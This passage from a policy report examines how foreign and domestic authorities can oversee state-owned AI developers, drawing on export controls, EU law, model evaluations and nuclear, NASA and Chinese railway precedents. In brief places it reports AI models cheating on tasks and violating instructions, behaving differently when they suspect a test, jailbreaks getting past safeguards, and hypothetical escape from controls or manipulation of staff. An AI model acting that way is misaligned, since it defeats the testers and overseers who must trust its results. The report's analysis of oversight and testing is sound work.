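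Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre fairly easily, but to learn what the chips are training, they need the operator's records and someone who understands them. The limits on Chinese involvement, a longstanding American concern in the Gulf, are also unclear from outside. Ten months after the approval, Humain released humain-m3, built by China's MiniMax, and the US government has not publicly treated this as a breach.

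For a breach, the bureau can revoke a company's licence, refuse it new ones or cut it off from American technology. The maximum civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, whereas California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If the chips cost $40,000 each, 35,000 of them would be worth $1.4 billion and the maximum fine would be $2.8 billion.

The Commerce Department has used these powers against a company with state shareholders. ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment whose largest shareholder is partly state-owned, admitted in 2017 that it had illegally shipped American technology to Iran. In April 2018 the department concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the staff responsible, and barred American companies from supplying it. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. To get the ban lifted, it paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow,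 replaced its board and agreed to ten years of oversight by compliance monitors chosen by the department and answerable to it.

ZTE's monitors checked its exports, not the safety of its products. But the case shows that a supplier's government can put its own inspectors inside a company that another state partly owns. It also shows that politics can interfere, since the settlement came after President Trump announced that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business.

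Politics would probably affect enforcement in the Gulf too. The UAE's ambassador said the chip approval followed "sustained engagement between both governments", according to The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025). In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, days before the 2025 inauguration, a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, had agreed to buy 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business for $500 million. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) relayed a Reuters report in August that the White House was drafting plans to make countries pick a side in the AI competition with China. An administration that wants the Gulf states on its side may be reluctant to cut off their chip supply over a missing safety test.

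The United States cannot use chip sales as leverage over Sber, because American sanctions already prevent it from buying American chips. It has little leverage over TeleAI, which has trained a large model entirely on Chinese-made chips. Conditions on chip sales work best on developers that still depend on American suppliers and expect to need more chips in a few years, such as Humain and G42.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

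When Microsoft announced its investment in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed an "intergovernmental assurance agreement". They negotiated it with the American and Emirati governments, but the binding commitments were between the companies. Microsoft said it covered the secure and responsible development and use of AI. Microsoft does not appear to have published the text, so outsiders cannot tell whether "responsible" includes tests for dangerous capabilities.

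Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Microsoft would not have to sue the state-linked company in Emirati courts, and could pursue G42's assets in many countries. Arbitration in London also reduces the risk that sovereign immunity would block enforcement, since under British law a state that agrees in writing to arbitration generally can't claim immunity from related court proceedings.

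However, Microsoft has a financial interest in G42's success. It owns shares in the company, Smith has sat on G42's board, and the two companies build data centres together. Finding a serious breach would damage Microsoft's own investment.

The partnership has grown since 2024. Microsoft obtained US licences to ship advanced chips to its own data centres in the UAE, and in November 2025 it said its spending in the country would reach $15.2 billion by the end of 2029. G42 published its safety framework in February 2025, but it had already promised one in Seoul, so the agreement may not be the reason. Neither company is publicly known to have commissioned an outside audit of compliance with the agreement or to have been penalised under it.

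### Selling a model in Europe

A foreign developer that wants to sell a general-purpose model in the EU must first appoint an *authorised representative*, a person or company based there that acts for it under the AI Act. The representative must check that the developer has written the required technical documentation and met its other duties, keep the documents for ten years, and hand them over if the AI Office gives a reason for asking.

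The documentation covers the model's design, training data, computing power, testing and evaluation results. It is not public, but the developer must publish a summary of the training data. The developer must also have a copyright policy. If the model is large enough to count as a systemic risk, the developer must add details of its evaluations to the documentation, including any attempts to make the model misbehave.

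The Commission doesn't approve models before they go on sale, so nobody in the AI Office has to read the file unless something prompts a request. If the Commission has doubts, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through the developer's interface or to its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. Its power to test models may be the strongest any foreign authority has over a state-owned developer, because it also covers closed models.

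The representative can also resign if it believes the developer is breaking the rules, and it must then immediately tell the AI Office why. A law firm with other clients might well do this. But a state-owned developer can appoint its own European subsidiary, whose managers would be reporting on their employer.

Open-weight models below the systemic-risk threshold don't need a representative, which probably exempts Apertus and several of the smaller Gulf and Chinese models. Humain would need one to sell the closed ALLaM 34B in Europe. It is not publicly known to have one, but it could have appointed one without public notice because the Act doesn't create a public register of representatives.

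At least one state-owned developer has signed the EU's code of practice. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Fastweb, an Italian telephone company that has developed an Italian language model called MIIA. The Swiss government owns 51% of Fastweb's parent company, Swisscom. State ownership therefore doesn't prevent a developer from signing, but we can learn little about dangerous models from this example, because MIIA is small and the code's safety chapter applies only to the largest models. Humain, G42, Sber and China Telecom were not on the list, and none is known to have signed since.

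Customers can require more than the law does by writing tests into their contracts. CAISI has an agreement to support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI through a shared government service, according to NIST. A hospital group or ministry buying from Humain could similarly insist on an outside test and the right to cancel. This depends on the customer having a choice of supplier, which a bank in Frankfurt has but a Saudi agency required to use the national model does not.

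### What outsiders can test for themselves

Foreign testers can assess an open-weight model without asking the developer for access. CAISSI has published assessments of several Chinese open-weight models, mostly under its earlier name, CAISI. None of these models came from a majority-state-owned developer, but the same method would work on Sber's GigaChat or China Telecom's TeleChat.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put the model about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, which makes it less likely that it picked ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The published evaluation covered capability and cost but not whether the model refused dangerous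 requests.

The GLM-5.2 assessment in July covered safety more fully. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own rented servers, so Z.ai could not watch the tests or change the model while they ran. CAISI also reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. The results below come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
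|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building working attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4% | Not tested | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Rewriting software in another language | 41.7% | 43.8% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

The Chinese models nearly matched the American ones on science questions but were far behind on hacking and software. A buyer or regulator who looked only at the science scores would have greatly overestimated the Chinese models' abilities in the other two areas.

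CAISI tested GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, for which Z.ai had not reported any results. In a hijacking attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to help in ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks CAISI tried succeeded.

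CAISI left the model's trained refusals in place, so its safeguard results understate the possible misuse.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In their own simulated tests for Anthropic, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models, but Anthropic chose the tests and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

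Criminals could download GLM-5.3 for about three weeks before CAISI's report appeared. Outside testing can warn people about an open-weight model, but it can stop a release only if the testers get access beforehand and someone has the power to act. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights, and their testing was more limited as a result. They said they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and their estimate of its overall cyber capability relied on a single benchmark.

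### What the weights do not show

Even with unlimited access to a model's weights, testers can learn little about the organisation that made it. A state laboratory could release a mediocre model and keep a much stronger one for its intelligence service, and foreign testers would know only about the weaker one. They also could not see whether an earlier version had escaped its controls during training, or how managers responded to warnings from staff.

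Testers also can't learn from the weights how the developer uses the model internally. Suppose a ministry gives its AI agents access to a military network and turns off the monitoring. The agents may run the same model that anyone can download, but the danger comes from their permissions, which aren't in the weights. An embedded assessor could find this problem, but a foreign laboratory almost certainly couldn't.

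Closed models are even harder for foreign agencies to test. An agency that wanted to test ALLaM 34B against Humain's wishes could open an ordinary account, but Humain could close the account, and the agency would see only the version with safeguards. A developer like Humain can largely avoid outside testing by keeping its weights closed and staying out of Europe.

### Whether a rival's tests can be trusted

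A government that owns an AI developer could reasonably object that CAISI isn't neutral. NIST has the centre both evaluate "adversary" systems, including for hidden malicious behaviour, and promote American technology. NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* linked DeepSeek's security flaws and censorship to risks for US national security, and its headline reads like a warning to customers. A Chinese buyer might suspect that CAISI was helping American companies win sales.

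The objection is stronger against CAISI's choice of models and presentation of results than against its measurements. CAISI has published findings that favour its rivals. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones on cost as well as performance, but a year later it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model it chose for comparison, on five of seven benchmarks. Others can easily check its results on Chrome attacks because researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed that benchmark and made it public. The software-rewriting test is private, so readers have to trust CAISI's results.

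Other testers have reached similar conclusions about the models' hacking ability. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, the same comparison CAISI made. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by a private company, Irregular, in which the model succeeded at multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violated its instructions.

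National bias is unlikely to explain why GLM-5.3's developer, a competitor and several governments all call the model good at hacking. Britain and Japan are American allies, so their agreement alone would not convince everyone, but the developer, Z.ai, also said GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark. The claim that GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak is less well supported, because the main published figures come from Anthropic.

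Testers from a rival country can be useful because they have no reason to protect the owner. An American official, for example, gains nothing by hiding a flaw in a Russian state bank's model to spare the bank embarrassment. A greater concern is that an intelligence service might keep a serious weakness secret to exploit it. Civilian testers who publish their methods are more useful to everyone else, and a finding deserves more confidence when a country outside the rivalry can repeat it.

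### Testing across borders

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the obvious place to organise such checks. It began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Switzerland were not founding members, so most of the governments that own or control the developers covered here were outside the network from the start.

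The network mainly works on how to test models. NIST notes that the network has published a list of key practices and open questions. The network is not a treaty inspection body, and membership does not give one institute the right to enter another country's laboratories.

Members have run joint tests, but mostly to compare their methods. An early exercise used Meta's Llama 3.1, and a later one tested models from Google and the French company Mistral in ten languages. Of the three companies, Mistral came closest to being state-backed, because France's public investment bank had a small stake in it. No member is publicly known to have tested another member's state-owned model for dangerous capabilities.

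They could start with models that are already public. Singapore's national AI programme produces the SEA-LION models, and a Japanese public research institute leads the LLM-jp project. Both have released open weights, so Britain's institute could test the Singaporean model while Singapore's tested the Japanese one. These models suit a trial because they are probably too weak to be dangerous and no government would have many secrets to protect. The institutes could agree on who publishes an unwelcome result before they test more dangerous models.

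Extending this to China would be much harder, though the two sides' stated positions partly overlap. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents collected in 2024 and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. Both governments also signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, held talks in Geneva and agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

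But agreeing that AI should be reliable and transparent to users is much easier than letting a rival's inspectors examine an unreleased model. The documents also predate President Trump's return to office. A more realistic first step would be for American and Chinese testers to run the same public benchmark on the same open-weight models, including one from a Chinese state company, and compare their scores. Neither side would have to admit an inspector, and a large gap between the scores would give both a specific result to investigate.

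## How governments have overseen their own hazardous programmes

No AI regulator has operated long enough to show which forms of oversight work when the government owns the developer. Governments have run nuclear weapons plants, spacecraft and railways for much longer, and have tried several ways of overseeing them. The three histories below all include a disaster or a scandal, because successful oversight leaves few public records, so they are better evidence of how oversight fails than of how often it fails.

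### The split of the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission made the country's nuclear weapons, and in 1954 Congress also told it to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power. When these two duties conflicted, the commission usually favoured promotion. In the mid-1960s it had Brookhaven National Laboratory update a 1957 study of the worst accident a reactor could have. Reactors had grown larger, so the new casualty estimates were much higher, and the commission kept them from the public until 1973. The division that developed reactors also controlled the money for safety research, so the regulatory staff depended on that division for evidence. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from government laboratories testified that they doubted the emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed.

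Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It gave licensing and inspection to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and gave weapons and research to an agency that became part of the Energy Department in 1977. The NRC can refuse a licence, fine an operator or shut a plant. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to close, one of them owned by a New York State authority, because of errors in the calculations of how their pipes would withstand an earthquake.

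The NRC also regulates reactors that the federal government owns, which makes it a useful precedent for AI. In 1985 the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority shut down all five of its working reactors because of safety and management problems. The authority had earlier escaped environmental law at Tellico by going to Congress, but it needed the NRC's agreement to restart the reactors. The first restarted in 1988. One at Browns Ferry, in Alabama, stayed shut until 2007, partly because the authority put off paying for repairs.

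The NRC's independence still depends on the president's restraint. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended.

### A safety board for the weapons plants

The 1974 reform left safety oversight of the nuclear weapons plants with the agency that ran them. Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), an advocacy group's account, argues that the government shielded these plants from outside oversight during the Cold War to maximise production, and that workers, neighbours and the environment suffered serious harm. In December 1949, for example, the Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding countryside in a secret experiment, which residents learned about in 1986.

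Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988. The Energy Department's *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026) attributes this to growing concern about how well the department was protecting workers and the public. Campaigners give a similar but more critical explanation.

DNFSB's *Enabling Statute of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) gives the board five members, all nuclear safety experts, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. No more than three may belong to one party, and none may work for the Energy Department or its contractors or have a significant financial relationship with them. The board can hire up to 130 staff, station inspectors at the plants and issue subpoenas, which a court can enforce. It can also set reporting requirements that bind the energy secretary even when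 the answer is classified.

The secretary must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever sites, people and information it considers necessary. The secretary can refuse someone access only if they have no security clearance or don't need the access for their work.

The board's main tool is a formal recommendation. It must consider risk and whether the remedy is technically and economically feasible, and it must show the secretary a draft at least 30 days before sending the final version, according to Counsel Stack's *Board recommendations*. The board then publishes the recommendation, and also sends it to the president when the danger is imminent or severe. The secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it in writing and, if he accepts, another 90 days to produce a plan. The Department of Energy (2024), for instance, published its acceptance of a recommendation on moving nuclear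 material around its sites, with a reply to each part and the name of the official responsible.

The secretary remains both operator and regulator, and the board cannot fine anyone, give orders or close a plant. If the board thinks a new plant's design is unsafe, it can say so, but the law forbids it to delay construction.

### What the board's advice achieved

In May 1994 the board issued Recommendation 94-1, about material left over from the Cold War. The Energy Department had stopped production abruptly, leaving plutonium and spent fuel in tanks, cans and pools meant for short-term storage. At Hanford, about 2,100 tonnes of fuel sat under water in two basins near the Columbia River. Much of it was corroding, and one basin had leaked.

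The board asked the department to put the most dangerous material into a stable form within two to three years. The department accepted, drew up a schedule for the whole weapons complex, and began sealing plutonium in welded steel containers meant to store it for up to 50 years. It finished removing the Hanford fuel in 2004, about seven years late. The board's public recommendation had changed how the department handled its leftover material, but the board could not force it to work faster.

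The department can also reject a recommendation outright, as it did with one from 2019 on safety at the tritium plants at Savannah River, in South Carolina. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. The board responded by requiring an annual report on safety improvements at the plants. According to a letter of 29 April from DNFSB (2026), the department did not submit the report due that month.

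In 1995 a committee appointed by the US energy secretary recommended outside regulation of the Department of Energy's nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later ran trial inspections at three of them. Another energy secretary, Bill Richardson, dropped the idea in 1999, so the department itself decided whether it would have an outside regulator.

### Two disputes over access

In May 2018 the Energy Department issued Order 140.1, which restricted how its staff dealt with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Contractors needed the department's permission to talk to the board's representatives, and officials could keep the board out of some meetings, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019). The department maintained that nothing would change, but a House committee replied that "a plain reading of the Order contradicts this".

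The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, sided with the board. Its report *Nuclear Safety* (2020) describes parts of the order as inconsistent with the law and long-standing practice. In December 2019, Congress had already narrowed the secretary's grounds for refusing access and confirmed that the board could see drafts and internal deliberations, provided it did not publish them. The department replaced the order in June 2020, and in February 2022 it and the board signed an agreement on access that Congress had told them to write.

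This settlement lasted for about as long as the department was willing to cooperate. In July 2025 DNFSB (2025) told Congress that the department had refused no requests in the previous six months. A year later DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit refusals and many unanswered requests in six months, and called its access problems the most significant in its history.

Among other items, the board was refused access to calls in which weapons sites discuss safety lessons. It was also refused the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules for two projects at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. The board also could not complete a review of electrical testers there. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive.

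Several refusals followed a memo of 10 March 2026 in which two senior department officials told field offices to withhold draft safety standards and refer doubtful requests to headquarters. The officials argued that the board was only an adviser, that the president and the secretary needed to deliberate in confidence, and that the safety of the weapons themselves lay outside the board's remit. The board is an adviser, but Congress had settled the question of drafts in 2019. The law does exclude weapon safety from the board's functions, but its next sentence gives the board any weapons information it needs for its other work.

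In July the board also stopped posting its inspectors' routine reports while it worked with the department on a review of sensitive information, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Some findings still came out, and ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) drew on a September staff report about the department's underground waste site in New Mexico. The access dispute continued into late November, when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) covered the board's exclusion from records at the Nevada nuclear site.

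In August 2026 the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of the directives it applies to itself and cancelled four. It describes this as a move from checking procedures to judging results. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) on 20 November, the department's acting inspector general was asked to investigate, partly because the changes might end standardised reporting of incidents and injuries. President Trump has also directed the department to train AI models under the Genesis Mission.

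### One member out of five

The safety board needs three members for a quorum. It has had fewer since January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired, leaving two members, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). The acting chair, Thomas Summers, finished his second term that October. This left Patricia Lee as the only member, with a term that runs to October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025).

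Congress had unintentionally made this more likely. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that a 2019 law stopped most members from serving past the end of their terms. The law made an exception for a member whose departure would cost the board its quorum. The board had already lost its quorum, so the exception apparently could not keep Summers in his seat.

For a year after losing its quorum, until January 2026, the board could still issue recommendations if the chair and another member agreed. The Spokesman-Review quoted GAO's warning that the board could then offer "only nonbinding advice". The secretary could always reject a recommendation but had to answer it in public, whereas he can ignore advice.

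Before he left, Summers gave senior staff the authority to keep issuing reporting requirements, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor*. Some department officials have still treated the missing quorum as a reason not to reply. The board says this has no basis in law. Only the president can fill the seat, and he is supposed to nominate a replacement within 180 days of a term ending or explain to a Senate committee why he hasn't. As of the Arms Control Association's briefing on 12 November 2026, the White House had not nominated enough people for a quorum.

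Funding was not the main problem for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The White House requested $45 million for the board for 2026 and again for 2027, according to ExchangeMonitor's *White House again seeking $45 million for DNFSB* (2026), but Congress provided only $42 million for 2026. Having its own staff also proved useful when federal funding lapsed in autumn 2025. The Department of Energy sent home most of the federal employees in its nuclear weapons agency, while contractors continued to handle nuclear material. The board kept monitoring the contractors, as DNFSB (2026) reminded the energy secretary in April.

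### NASA after Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. In August 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, led by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, concluded that NASA's organisation was as much to blame as the foam.

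NASA owned the shuttle, wrote its safety rules and decided when it flew. Before the Columbia disaster, managers were working towards a target date of 19 February 2004 for launching a major section of the International Space Station, and some had a screensaver that counted down to it. Foam had hit earlier shuttles without causing a disaster, so managers had come to see it as a maintenance issue. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing that foam had hit, but managers did not pursue the requests. The investigators found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

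The shuttle programme paid for much of the work of NASA's safety staff, so they depended on the managers they were supposed to challenge, and they said very little in the crucial meetings. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, another commission had already called for a safety office independent of the programmes. NASA had created an office at headquarters but had not given it control of the safety staff or their funding.

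Gehman's board proposed an independent *technical authority*, a body of engineers who would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and decide every request to waive one. Headquarters would pay them directly, and they would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. This would stop a programme manager who was running late from approving an exception to a safety rule.

NASA set up such an authority, and around 2006 replaced it with separate engineering, safety and medical authorities spread across its centres, with funding independent of the programmes. The shuttle flew 22 more times, until 2011, without losing another crew. This is encouraging but weak evidence that safety improved, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would still have had about a two in three chance of completing 22 flights safely.

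NASA also has a standing outside panel, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created in 1968 after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts. NASA's administrator appoints its members, and it can only advise. In April 2002 its departing chair, Richard Blomberg, told Congress that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle's safety. NASA had replaced five of the panel's nine members the year before. Some of them suspected their warnings were the reason, which NASA denied. After Gehman's board criticised the panel as having little influence, all of its members resigned in September 2003.

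In 2005 Congress strengthened NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel by requiring it to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA's administrator. Since then it has criticised NASA publicly and fairly bluntly. In April 2025 one of its members said that the International Space Station had entered the riskiest period of its existence, partly because of air leaks and too little money. But the panel still can't stop a flight, and the administrator it criticises still chooses its members.

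The Columbia investigators admired Naval Reactors, which both designs and regulates the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers. The US Navy and the Energy Department run it jointly, and it has had no known reactor accident. Its director serves for eight years, much longer than most military postings, and its engineers have real authority over ships and shipyards. An owner can evidently regulate itself well, but the Navy has an unusual reason to do so because its own sailors live near the reactors. Outsiders also have to take much of the safety record on trust.

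### The Chinese railway ministry

Until 2013, China's Ministry of Railways built the lines, ran the trains, wrote the safety rules and checked that its own staff followed them. It also had its own police. Its minister, Liu Zhijun, was rapidly building the world's largest high-speed network when the Communist Party removed him over corruption in February 2011.

On the evening of 23 July 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province. A train stopped, but a design flaw caused the equipment to keep showing the track as empty, and a second train hit the first. The collision killed 40 people and injured at least 172.

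The ministry reopened the line within about a day and a half. By then, workers had broken up and buried part of the wreckage beside the track, which many people took for a cover-up. Rescuers also found a two-year-old girl alive after officials had said there were no more survivors. Millions of angry messages appeared on Weibo, the Chinese social network, and even some state media joined in. On 28 July the premier, Wen Jiabao, visited the site and promised an open investigation.

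The State Council, China's cabinet, took charge of the inquiry, but railway officials were at first among its leaders. On 10 August the State Council removed them and added outside experts. It also slowed the trains and suspended approval of new lines, which showed that the central government could stop the ministry's work when it wanted to. Meanwhile, propaganda officials told newspapers to drop their own investigations.

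The inquiry published its report on 28 December, more than three months late. The investigators blamed the signalling company for the flawed design, the ministry for putting the equipment into service without proper review, and railway staff for handling the emergency badly. They held 54 people responsible, including Liu. This was remarkably frank for a Chinese inquiry into a powerful ministry, though the government probably wouldn't have gone so far if people hadn't seen pictures of the diggers.

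In March 2013 China's legislature abolished the ministry. A new state company, China Railway Corporation, took over the trains, and a new National Railway Administration, under the transport ministry, took over safety. The high-speed network has since grown several times over without another collision on this scale. The split is only part of the explanation, because the lower speeds, the equipment repairs and the removal of corrupt officials came first. The regulator also started out ranked half a step below the railway company, which held the rank of a full ministry. China's environmental inspectors had the same problem with the oil companies.

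### Five features of an independent overseer

An overseer needs five things to check its own government:

- **Separate appointment:** someone other than the programme's managers chooses its members, and the managers cannot dismiss them.
- **A separate budget:** the programme does not pay for its own inspection.
- **Access:** the overseer decides which sites, records and people it needs to see.
- **Publication:** it can tell the public what it found without the owner's approval.
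- **Power to stop work:** it can halt an operation, or withhold a permission that the operation needs.

| Overseer | Who appoints it | Who pays | Access | Publication | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators inside the Atomic Energy Commission | The commission | The commission | Wide, but dependent on colleagues' research | When the commission allowed it | Over civilian reactors only |
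| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | President and Senate | Congress and licence fees | Wide | Yes, except for secrets | Yes |
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | President and Senate | Congress | Wide in law, much narrower in 2026 | Yes, but the department reviews it for sensitive information | No |
| Columbia Accident Investigation Board | NASA | NASA | Wide | Yes | No |
| Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel | NASA | NASA | Largely up to NASA | Yes | No |
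| Wenzhou inquiry | State Council | The state | Wide | One report, when the State Council allowed it | No, but the State Council could |

The power to stop work seems to matter most, at least when the overseer is also separately appointed. It is the clearest difference between the NRC and the safety board. The NRC could keep the Tennessee Valley Authority's reactors idle until it was satisfied, while the board waited ten years for the department to finish a job it had agreed to do in three. The regulators inside the Atomic Energy Commission could also refuse a licence, but their employer wanted the reactors built. The power to fine is probably less important, since Konisky and Teodoro found that regulators use it less often against public bodies.

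Publication is the best substitute for the power to stop work. It helped the safety board in 1994 and forced the Chinese government to act in 2011. But it works only if it embarrasses somebody with power, and it can come too late. Blomberg warned publicly ten months before the space shuttle Columbia broke up.

Access is the part of oversight that an owner can most easily take away, because dropping a few inspectors from a mailing list attracts less public attention than dismissing a regulator. The safety board lost access within months, even though it had a statute, a signed agreement and years of precedent to support its claim. Its subpoena power should have helped, but suing the department to enforce a subpoena would be a drastic step for an agency with one member.

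Leaving a seat empty can also have the same effect as dismissing a member. Separate appointment protected the safety board's members from the energy secretary, but it didn't stop a president from leaving seats empty. A legislature could reduce this risk by letting members stay until their successors take office. American law allowed this for the safety board until Congress ended it in the same act that strengthened the board's access.

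### Where AI is different

A regulator that shuts down a reactor or grounds a shuttle removes most or all of the danger. Shutting down an AI model is less final, because anyone who has downloaded or stolen a copy can keep running it. An AI overseer therefore needs the power to stop a model before its release, and perhaps before the end of training for the most capable models.

AI development is also much faster. The safety board's procedure allows 165 days in total: 30 for the draft, 45 for the secretary's reply and 90 for a plan. Humain released its version of MiniMax's M3 about three months after the original came out, so a similar board could still be waiting for a plan after the model it had criticised was out of date. A year without a quorum would make the delay even longer. An AI overseer would need the power to order a short pause immediately and debate it afterwards.

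The hazards of AI are also harder to measure. Inspectors can detect radiation with instruments and compare it with a legal limit. Gehman's investigators showed that foam could have broken the shuttle's wing by firing a piece at a wing panel, which made a hole about 40 centimetres across. No test for dangerous AI capabilities is as decisive. A model may fail at a task because the tester prompted it badly, and it may behave differently if it takes the people in a test for simulations, as Mythos 5 often did. A ministry that wants to release its model will therefore be able to find an expert who doubts an unfavourable result. The rule has to assign the burden of proof in advance, and it should not repeat the mistake of NASA's managers, who expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

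AI is easier to oversee in one respect. An overseer that holds a copy of a model can run the same situation thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, which investigators could not do with the space shuttle Columbia's last flight. The UK AI Security Institute did this after its own incident. An overseer can do it years later without the developer's help, provided it got the copy and the original records before anyone had a reason to withhold them.

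## Proposed oversight bodies for a government AI project

Several researchers have proposed oversight bodies for a government AI project that does not yet exist. Most write about the United States and *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work. No government has tried any of these designs, so the arguments for them rely mainly on comparisons with older programmes.

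### A safety plan for a single American project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) is the most detailed plan. It assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its direct control, and takes no position on whether it should. The paper draws on semi-structured interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance but does not give their number or identities, so readers cannot tell whether a recommendation had wide support or came from one person.

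The plan has seven features:

| Feature | What it requires | Who outside the project gains a check |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Staff report dangerous capabilities upwards and have a protected way to dissent | Nobody directly |
| Pause protocols | Technical staff can stop a training run | Nobody directly |
| Board oversight | Experts approve large training runs and internal uses of a model | Congress, which would create the board by law |
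| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work and another estimates the risk | Congress, if the auditor is a special inspector general |
| Geopolitics division | Analysts track rival countries and plan for crises | Nobody |
| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with AI treaties | Foreign governments, if a treaty follows |
| Automated research plan | The project limits how far AI may speed up its own research | The board |

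The proposed internal reporting would be useful. Technical staff would report every quarter, whenever training computation grew by a set multiple, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. But the reports would go to the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and the project's own auditors and risk team, so Congress and the public would not automatically see them.

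Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a colleague on duty, who would have no contact with the model so that the model could not manipulate them. Whoever called the halt would then have to justify it, perhaps within an hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. If nobody below the board resolved the concern, the board would decide whether to resume the run. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a saboteur could abuse this power and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause.

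The board would also vote at planned checkpoints: before training, after the main phase of training, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems. At each one, the technical team would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more capable than today's, so the plan would probably cause long delays, which its author accepts.

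### The board's powers and its empty seats

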